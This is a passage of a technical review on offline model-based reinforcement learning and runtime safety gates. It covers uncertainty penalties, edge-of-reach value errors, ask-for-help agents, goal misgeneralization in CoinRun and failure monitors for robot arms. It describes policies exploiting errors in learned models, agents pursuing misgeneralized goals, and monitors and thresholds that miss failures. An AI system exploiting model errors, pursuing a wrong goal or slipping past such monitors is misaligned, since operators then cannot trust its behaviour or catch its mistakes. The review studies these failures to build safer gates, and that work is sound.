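Yu and colleagues tested how much the penalty matters by removing it. Two of their tasks force the policy to leave the data. The logs show a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" running forwards, but the new rewards are for jumping and for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns:

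| Penalty | HalfCheetah, original task | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not measured |

The penalty made no difference on the original task but was decisive on the other two. Even with the penalty, the ant managed an angle of 45 degrees fairly well but failed at 60 and 90.

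In *COMBO*, an overlapping team (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) later examined the same score on the same two new tasks. They fitted a line from the score to the true model error and found that the score predicted the error poorly. A score can therefore raise returns a great deal without measuring error well. Even so, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists inaccurate uncertainty estimates as a common cause of poor performance in penalty methods.

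### Where single-model scores could be blind

All the experiments in this section use ensembles, so the claims about how a single-model score could fail under the same optimization pressure are inferences from how these scores work.

Feature collapse is the most worrying case. If the pond has the same features as asphalt, it gets the same low uncertainty score, and a dynamics model that uses those features will also predict that it behaves like asphalt. The prediction is then badly wrong where the score is low, so optimization favors policies that go there.

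A policy might also exploit gaps between clusters of logged actions, because the feature-covariance score can be zero midway between two clusters, as in the counterexample to DARL's theorem. For example, if some logged trips pass a bollard on the left and the rest pass it on the right, a policy could steer straight into the bollard without a penalty.

Some scores also stop growing far from the data. SNGP's variance is close to its maximum of 1 at a feature distance of 3. Suppose the model wrongly predicts an extra return of 1 for every unit of distance, and the penalty is 5 times the variance. The policy then loses 2 by moving a distance of 3 from the data, but gains 25 by moving a distance of 30. A bounded score can still be admissible if rewards are bounded too, but only with a weight large enough to cover the worst possible error. An engineer who tunes the weight for performance may choose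 a much smaller one. Because the score is almost flat far from the data, its gradient does not lead the policy back.

The closest direct evidence comes from the experiment in which a random-network penalty detected unfamiliar actions, but a policy could not use it to return to the data. The experiment did not test any of these three failures.

### Perfect dynamics and wrong values

Even an admissible score for the dynamics can leave value errors uncorrected. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept everything else the same. Every penalty for model uncertainty then becomes zero, so all methods that rely on one reduce to the same algorithm. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over three datasets per robot. MOBILE penalizes model uncertainty, and RAVL is the researchers'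 own remedy:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, which fits Walker2d and most of the Hopper results but not HalfCheetah.

This happens because these methods simulate only short trips. Suppose the log covers a street up to a doorway, and each simulated trip starts at a logged state and lasts five steps of one metre. A point five metres beyond the doorway can then appear only as the last state of a trip. The algorithm uses the estimated value of that point in the target for the state before it, but never simulates an action from the point itself, so no reward can correct the estimate. If the estimate is 1,000 too high, Bellman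 updates can carry about 951 of the excess back to the doorway at γ = 0.99. Sims and colleagues call such a point an edge-of-reach state, because a policy can reach it in the final step but never earlier.

Training then favours actions that lead to the most overvalued of these states. In a two-dimensional toy world with exact dynamics, performance improved at first, but the policy later moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states alone, just 0.4% of the states used in training, solved the problem. On Walker2d, the estimated values grew so large that they would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10.

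RAVL trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The networks disagree at edge-of-reach states because none of them has been trained there. Sims and colleagues also found that the usual model penalties correlate with this disagreement, probably because both usually grow away from the logged states. They conclude that these penalties worked mainly by unintentionally suppressing edge-of-reach errors. The collapse under true dynamics is strong evidence for this on D4RL, but the researchers note that learned models are unusually accurate there. Model error may matter more on other tasks.

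A single-model score might also detect these states if it measured distance from the states the value network has trained on, rather than from the log. Sims and colleagues did not test this.

### Accurate models can reverse the ranking of policies

Besides avoiding overestimation, a model should rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an imperfect model almost never ranks all of them correctly. The paper calls a model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher return in the model and the other has the higher return in reality. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy that gives every action some probability. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking,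 all policies have the same return in the model, or all policies have the same return in reality.

The proof is based on how the return changes when a policy changes slightly. If some small change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that they then rank all policies identically. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies, so discarding bad policies does not avoid the problem.

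A reversal may be tiny, however, and the theorem does not say that training will find it. The paper therefore also works out how accurate a model must be to rule out large reversals. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies can be reversed by more than ε on both sides if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

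At γ = 0.99, the left-hand side is 100, which is also the largest possible return. Ruling out reversals of more than 1, or 1% of that return, requires δ to be at most about 0.0001, which means the model may misplace no more than about one ten-thousandth of the probability at any state and action. At γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.012.

MOPO's bound is compatible with this theorem. An admissible penalty guarantees that the chosen policy earns at least its penalized return, but a good policy can still have a lower penalized return than a worse one.

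### Absorbing states

One response is to end a simulated rollout as soon as it reaches an unfamiliar state-action pair. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. In the theory, a pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, while the implementation uses a different test, whether the largest disagreement among four models is below a tuned threshold.

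If the model has the correct distribution of starting states, the return in this pessimistic model can exceed the real return by at most 2γαR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 20, on a scale where returns can range from −100 to 100. The loss relative to the best policy also depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region, because discounting reduces the effect of a late entry.

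In tests on simulated robots, the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. Planning in the ordinary model also worked at first, but on three of the four robots the real return could fall after a few hundred training steps. Lu and colleagues found that the published code has no HALT state and uses a different negative reward from the one in the paper, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from HALT.

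The size of that reward matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a trip in an uncertain region, with no reward afterwards, is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero. With that reward, the delivery robot's policy would learn to seek out unknown regions. A 30-minute delivery earns a total of −20 (+10 for the parcel and −30 for the time), while entering an unknown region immediately would end the trip at about 0.

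Unlike MOPO's gradual penalty, a hard threshold rejects even a route that crosses one slightly uncertain square before returning to familiar streets. Neither method helps with the pond if the uncertainty score there is low.

### Conservative values without a score

COMBO does without an explicit uncertainty score. It lowers the estimated values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises those of logged pairs. In a table of values, each update amounts to

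Q(s, a) ← Bellman target − β(ρ − d)/m

where ρ is how often the policy visits the pair in the model, d is how often it occurs in the log, and m is its share of the mixed training data. Suppose half of that data comes from the log and half from the policy's simulated trips. If the pond has ρ = 0.1 and d = 0, then m = 0.05 and the update lowers its value by 2β. If a street has ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.3, then m = 0.2 and the update raises its value by β.

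The penalty thus lowers the estimated value of any state-action pair that the policy visits more often than it appears in the log, without having to detect that the pair is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, the average estimated value at the starting states is at most the true value. This is a weaker condition than MOPO's, which requires a bound on the error at every state and action.

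| Task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Ant, running at an angle (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm, closing a door (success) | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

The logs for the door task came from policies trained to open the door. The researchers chose COMBO's settings without running policies in the simulator, which makes its lead more relevant to real offline learning. But the methods differ in more than their use of uncertainty estimates, so the comparison does not prove that poor estimates made the other methods perform worse.

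COMBO could still fail under feature collapse. If the value network gives the pond and the street identical features, lowering the pond's value also lowers the street's, and training on the logged trips raises both again. COMBO also doesn't produce a signal that a gate could use.

### Simulating only where the model is certain

The remaining approach limits where the agent uses its model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, which stops a simulated rollout when ensemble disagreement reaches a threshold, or after ten steps. The threshold is a tuned multiple of the 95th percentile of disagreement on first simulated steps, and it adapts during training. MACURA learned faster than earlier methods of its kind on most of the simulated robots tested.

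MACURA depended on the quality of its uncertainty score, and training diverged when a less reliable measure replaced it. A high threshold let the agent exploit model errors, but a very low one also made training unstable, probably because the value networks overfitted the narrow range of remaining data. Because MACURA learns online, data from the real environment can correct some of the errors that its threshold lets through, a correction that is impossible offline.

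Unlike sending the agent to HALT, stopping a simulation this way still requires a value estimate for what happens after the cut, so the last state can become an edge-of-reach state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with much longer simulations. After H simulated steps, the uncertain final value enters the target with weight γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. The paper's method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and often simulates 64 to 512 steps, stopping early where ensemble disagreement is high. Over 33 datasets, it was competitive with the leading cautious methods, while versions with short simulations failed because they overestimated values.

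NEUBAY's policy can also try an unfamiliar action after deployment and adapt to the result. In a test with two slot machines, only one of which appeared in the log, the policy tried the unlogged machine and switched to it if it paid better. A strongly penalized agent never tried that machine. Trying unfamiliar actions is useful when a bad result costs one coin, but not when the action is as dangerous as driving onto the pond.

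Small errors can add up over a long trip even if every step looks safe. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) therefore describe two stopping rules in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. A trip ends when the uncertainty of one step is too high, or when the sum over all steps passes a second limit. NUNO's cutoff also uses a running sum, but of a learned distance score. With this approach, a small unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model.

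The same group also trains a safety filter inside the model. The filter replaces any action that would eventually lead to a failure with the closest action that would not, and it treats entering an uncertain region as a failure. It reduced failures during training about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures. The researchers state that the filter gives no rigorous guarantee, and it would allow the crossing if the model were confidently wrong about the pond.

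## Simulated handover: agents that ask for help

Unlike a penalty, a gate leaves the policy unchanged, but it needs someone to choose its threshold and a person or another controller ready to take over. Researchers have proved guarantees for such gates and tested them in games and simulated robot tasks, usually with a second trained agent or a scripted controller as the expert.

### Setting the threshold

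Suppose the delivery robot's gate has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Keeping that chance to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. However, false alarms tend to cluster because successive camera images are alike. If each block of ten steps either triggers the gate throughout or not at all, the trip has only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and a 1% rate gives an 18% chance of at least one.

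Most alarms can be false even when the gate is fairly accurate. Suppose 1% of states are dangerous, and the gate flags 90% of the dangerous states and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 states, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the costs. A takeover that costs c and prevents harm worth m in a dangerous state is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds c/m. If an operator's time costs 2 per alarm and a fall through the ice costs 1,000, a takeover is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, and the 585 alarms cost 1,170 but prevent 90,000 of harm. If the danger is only a scratched wheel that costs 10, the alarms prevent 900 of harm, which is less than they cost, and the robot would do better without the gate.

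A distance score is not a probability, so an engineer needs recorded outcomes to find out how often danger occurs at each score. The calculation also assumes that the takeover works. A robot 5 metres from the pond and moving at 1.5 metres per second will reach it in just over 3 seconds, too soon for a remote operator who needs 10 seconds to understand the scene. The robot could stop by itself, but stopping in the middle of a road is also dangerous. A propagated score can trigger the handover earlier.

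### Asking a mentor when past advice is too far away

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that a distance-based gate can be safe under certain assumptions. The agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in situation x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs, because only whether a catastrophe happened is visible in reality.

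To reuse advice, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose L is 0.002 per metre and the mentor advised driving straight on at a spot half a metre away. Doing the same here then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and advice about other sections does not reveal it. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks for help only 1,000 times in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong half the time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000,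 while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero can fail this badly in the worst case.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, occasionally asks the mentor, at random, what to do, and lowers the weights of candidates that would have chosen a different action. It then uses the weights to choose a candidate, which proposes an action. Before acting, the algorithm finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks for help.

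The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the added risk of each mistake to L times the threshold. As T grows, the algorithm uses a smaller threshold, and both the total added risk and the rate of asking fall to zero.

The check depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. If the mentor turned left at the edge of the pond, that advice does not support driving straight from a spot one metre away. A gate that measured only the distance to the nearest logged state would give the same result for both actions.

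The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor regularly takes the shortcut along the cycle lane, the agent may learn to do the same.

### Errors that nobody can undo

A robot that never moved might avoid catastrophe, but it would do no useful work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn rewards, cannot start again and may enter states from which they cannot return. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell in advance which is which.

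Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy from the states the agent has reached. By that standard, a robot at the bottom of the pond is behaving optimally, because no action could earn more reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

The proof divides the agent's shortfall into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the other from reaching worse states than the mentor would. Reaching worse states can lose the agent up to one unit of reward at every remaining step, so the proof has to bound how likely it is. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the catastrophe guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can use payoffs that represent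 the probability of entering any given set of states. If the total added risk is at most R, the shortfall over T steps is at most (T + 1)R. Since R falls to zero as T grows, so does the average shortfall per step.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier method for neural agents on simulated control tasks. The agent learns to detect and avoid irreversible states. If it enters one anyway, for example by pushing an object off a table, it asks for help. The method needed fewer interventions than existing methods, but asking afterward works only if a person can fix the problem.

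### What the guarantee needs from the distance

If a network gives the frozen pond and asphalt the same features, the distance between them is zero. The mentor drives on when on asphalt, so local generalization then requires that driving on be exactly as safe on the ice as the action the mentor would take there. No value of L makes this true, so feature collapse invalidates the guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues use X-rays to illustrate the problem. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone violates the assumption, and a suitable distance would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need L or the representation as inputs, but it does need exact nearest-neighbour distances in a representation that satisfies the assumption. The researchers compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar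 inputs, which is still an open problem.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of dimensions n, because the mentor's advice has to cover the whole space. Over T steps, the bound on questions is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, for a million steps this gives questions on about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, the bound would take 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

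### A coin in the wrong place

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could reduce the damage. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. A second agent, trained on the test levels, supplied the action whenever the first asked for help.

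Five of the scores came from the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action. Two others used Deep SVDD, a single-model detector, with one applied to the raw image and the other to the agent's features. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre, then scores a new input by its distance from that centre. This objective is prone to feature collapse because a network can minimize it by mapping every input to the centre.

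The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared methods when they asked for help on the same share of steps. Every method beat playing without help. Deep SVDD on the agent's features did better than the action-based scores, and Deep SVDD on raw images did barely better than them. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the action-based scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

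With the action-based scores, the agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Random requests came throughout the level. At a rate of 10%, there is an 88% chance of at least one request in any 20 steps. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this early guidance explains the good results.

The thresholds provide further evidence that the agent did not react to the change. Each threshold triggered on almost the same percentage of steps in testing as in training. If the misplaced coin had made the agent much less certain, the percentage should have risen.

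Trinh and colleagues trained two further asking rules directly on the test levels to see how much better the timing could be. Both outperformed every other method and the expert playing alone. The rule that used raw images triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and on none when it was absent. The rule that used the first agent's features triggered requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mainly near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

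### Why a wrong goal raises no alarm

In the training levels, running to the right-hand wall and running to the coin earned the same reward, so the two goals could not be told apart from the data. The agent had good evidence that running right earned reward. Its features could omit the coin without any loss of reward, and a score based on such features would not change when the coin moved. The coin does appear in the raw images, but it covers few pixels compared with the background and the monsters.

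The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose every customer on its training routes has a yellow doormat, and the robot learns to leave parcels on yellow mats. On a new street, the right house has a grey mat and the house next door has a yellow one. The robot may drive confidently to the wrong door, because the path and the mat both look familiar. An ensemble would help only if some of its members had learned to use the house number instead.

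*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that must visit several places in the correct order. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. In the test, one of the new partners visited the places in the worst possible order. Such a partner can look familiar even though following it is wrong. The agent also receives its past rewards as input, so a novelty score might detect a run of penalties, but only after the first mistakes.

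Language-model agents that write code can also fail to recognize when they need help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models scored 75–89% when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that the instructions were incomplete or ambiguous. The paper reports that further reinforcement learning can close this gap, which suggests that agents can learn when to ask.

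### Nineteen environments and a price for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of asking for help in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice had learned a set of training tasks, and an expert could handle harder or altered test tasks. A rule decided at every step which of them acted, so the novice could also take control back. The methods had to produce this rule without access to the expert or the test tasks.

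Each step of help carries a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 per step of help, or 2 for 40 steps. The benchmark measures the average return at six values of α, up to 1, and summarizes the results as the area under the curve, so a method has to do well whether the penalty is small or large.

To choose thresholds without test data, the researchers simulated the handover on the training tasks. A novice with less training took the novice's role, and the real novice took the expert's. In most environments, choosing the threshold under the true test conditions would have improved results only slightly. But the simulation requires an estimate of how badly the novice will do on the test tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they could not build a weakened novice that matched this estimate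 closely enough.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the rate chosen in rehearsal, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several of them. Random asking is a useful control because the agent gets help without using any information about the current state.

Scores based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly the video games and robot-arm tasks. Deep SVDD did well in a maze where stepping into lava is fatal. There, a version using the novice's features and action probabilities came close to a near-optimal rule trained on the test tasks with the expert.

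These results are weak evidence against novelty detectors in general. Danesh and colleagues used Deep SVDD's default settings, and they describe its handover rule in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, the novice hands over when an input is far from the centre, but according to the appendix, it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix and higher scores meant less familiar inputs, the novice asked for help in its most familiar states. These figures come from the first version of *YRC-Bench* (Danesh et al., 2025), which was later published in a journal. Neither the CoinRun study nor this first version tested SNGP or a nearest-neighbour score.

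A better threshold would probably not have closed the gap to the best possible rules. Replacing the candidate rules with neural networks trained under test conditions greatly improved results in 10 of the 19 environments. On a box-packing task, even the worst of these networks scored 0.83, while the best method without access to the test conditions scored 0.73. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple for deciding when to hand over.

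### Falling back on a safe policy

A robot without an expert on call can hand over to a cautious policy that it already has. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduced SOOPER, which lets a robot try a new policy but returns control to a safe one before the expected cost of an episode exceeds a budget d. Costs might represent collisions, for example. Before taking action a at step t, SOOPER calculates

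cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a)

Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the safe policy. It includes λ times the dynamics model's uncertainty at every step. The robot takes the new policy's action if the total is below d, and the safe policy's action otherwise.

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. On a familiar street, the predicted further cost is 3 and the uncertainty adds 1, for a total of 8, so the new policy keeps control. On an unfamiliar shortcut, the uncertainty adds 4, which brings the total to 11, so the safe policy takes over. If the robot had incurred a cost of only 1, the total for the shortcut would be 8 and the new policy would keep control. The gate therefore depends on the robot's past costs and predicted future costs as well as its current state.

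Wendl and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within a known uncertainty band, as in the guarantees for Gaussian process models, and that the robot starts with a safe policy. The theorem's λ can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a largest cost of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a band of two standard deviations, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at one step then adds about 6 to the predicted cost.

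The new policy trains in a learned model, where an episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. This avoids the perverse incentive that a HALT state worth zero would create, because the new policy has a reason to avoid a handover only if it can earn more by staying in control.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on all five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. In five training runs on a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit. But the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, so the results do not show that a single-model score would work as well.

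The budget also limits only the average cost. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred still meets the limit.

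## Physical robots and vehicles: novelty detectors that trigger a fallback

A gate on a physical robot needs a fallback that works at the moment the gate triggers, such as a slower controller, a controlled stop or a person. Researchers have tested such gates on small vehicles, robot arms and humanoids. Several recent designs do not rely on novelty alone, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations and sometimes fail in familiar ones.

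### A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

A robot that must always be able to stop within the space it can see has to approach every corner slowly. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) let a camera-guided robot drive faster by using a neural network to predict collisions. Because the network could be badly wrong in a new kind of place, they added an autoencoder, whose reconstruction error is usually higher for images unlike the training data. Suppose the average squared pixel error is at most 0.03 in familiar corridors and the threshold is 0.04. A forest image with an error of 0.12 would then make the robot ignore the network and return to its cautious behaviour.

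In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than the cautious controller alone. In new ones it slowed down, kept moving and collected images for further training. *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (Richter, 2017) added automatic labelling, so the robot could start with no training and gradually learn new types of environment. Because it keeps learning, it need not repeat the same false alarms forever, as a robot that always stops can. Each false alarm also slows it by only a third at most. The speed gain does not measure how often the autoencoder would reconstruct a dangerous new scene well enough to let the robot drive fast.

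*GONet* (2018) estimated from camera images where a robot could drive and used these estimates to trigger an automatic emergency stop. In demonstrations, this kept a robot from hitting obstacles or falling down stairs.

### Handing control to a person during training

A novelty detector can also signal when a person should demonstrate the task. In a training method called DAgger, the agent acts, an expert supplies the correct actions for the states the agent reaches, and the agent retrains on the enlarged dataset. This takes a lot of the expert's time. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes two earlier ways to reduce that time. SafeDAgger uses a learned safety predictor to decide when to ask the expert, and EnsembleDAgger uses the disagreement among several models.

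RND-DAgger, from *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024), uses the random network distillation error, described earlier as an offline penalty, instead of an ensemble. The expert takes over when this error marks a state as unfamiliar, and hands back control once the agent has returned to familiar states and a minimum time has passed. Without that minimum, an error fluctuating around the threshold could switch control back and forth several times a second. The paper reports a much lower expert workload than with EnsembleDAgger, because RND-DAgger does not need an expert action at every step to decide who should act.

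The method assumes that the agent needs help only in unfamiliar states. An agent that has learned to leave parcels on yellow doormats would therefore get no correction at a wrong house that also has a yellow doormat.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Recent monitors for robot arms often learn only from successful runs, because failures are costly to collect and too varied to list. Many set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. The simplest version has four steps:

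1. Record M successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Find the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these M peaks and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the acceptable false-alarm rate.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 peaks. With 19 recorded runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks, and the new run exceeds it with probability 1/20. That probability applies to the whole run, however many times the robot checks its score. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. With ten runs, the best possible guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

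Scores often rise and fall during a task, so a constant threshold can be too loose at one stage and too strict at another. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold change over time in their system, FAIL-Detect. They split the successful runs into two groups. The first group provides the average score μₜ at each step t and a scale sₜ, which can reflect how much the scores vary there. For each run j in the second group, they find the largest scaled rise above the average:

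Dⱼ = maxₜ (scoreₜ − μₜ)/sₜ

The 95th percentile of these values, h, gives the threshold μₜ + h·sₜ. (The paper's appendix reverses the subtraction, which would calibrate the threshold on drops in the score.) Suppose h is 1.8. If the average μₜ is 2 and the scale sₜ is 0.5 while an arm reaches for a towel, the threshold is 2.9. If the average is 5 and the scale is 2 while the arm folds the towel, the threshold is 8.6. A score of 6 therefore triggers an alarm during the reach but not during the fold.

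In the hardware experiments, Xu and colleagues calculated h from 12 to 23 runs per setting. Only the settings with 23 runs had enough for a 5% guarantee.

### Why the guarantee does not cover failures

A conformal threshold limits false alarms on successful runs but does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. The limit holds because new successes resemble recorded ones, but failures could score higher, lower or the same. For example, a monitor that ignores the robot and draws one random number per run, with a threshold at δ = 5%, raises false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs but also catches no more than about 5% of failures.

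*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 thesis, points out that a guarantee on detection would require data from failed runs as well. Even then, it would cover only failures like those in the data. The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds in a new setting, because successful runs there may score higher than the recorded ones.

In the FAIL-Detect hardware tests, a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The researchers changed the folding task by crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and the cleaning task by replacing the usual white towel with a green one. With thresholds set using familiar runs, most methods did worse in these new conditions and at times flagged most runs, including nearly all the successes. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those successes were slow and jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.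 Thresholds based on successes in each new setting worked better, but the robot first had to succeed there 17 to 30 times.

### Novelty in what the robot observes

FAIL-Detect's most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network f trained to turn familiar observations into random noise. An observation O combines camera features with the robot's joint positions. The score is the squared length of O + f(O), which should be larger for unfamiliar observations. If training pairs each observation with independent noise of mean zero, the best single-step prediction is f(O) = −O, which makes O + f(O) zero. The score then measures how badly the network reproduces an observation, much like Richter and Roy's autoencoder error.

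Xu and colleagues judged the scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since an engineer would have to choose a score before seeing the results. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera features.

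The alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as a part slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the drop.

### Requiring two signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which combines novelty with uncertainty about what to do next. The novelty signal is the random network distillation error on the features that the policy extracts from its observations. For the uncertainty signal, the policy generates many possible action sequences for the same observation, and FIPER measures their entropy, or how unpredictably they are spread. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two widely separated groups of actions, even if it handles both routes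 well. Entropy stays low if each group is tight.

FIPER adds up each signal over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. If each signal alone has a false-alarm rate of at most δ, so does the combination. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Alarm times count from the start of the run, as a share of the time limit:

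| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successes | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signals, separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either signal, conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either signal, separate threshold at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

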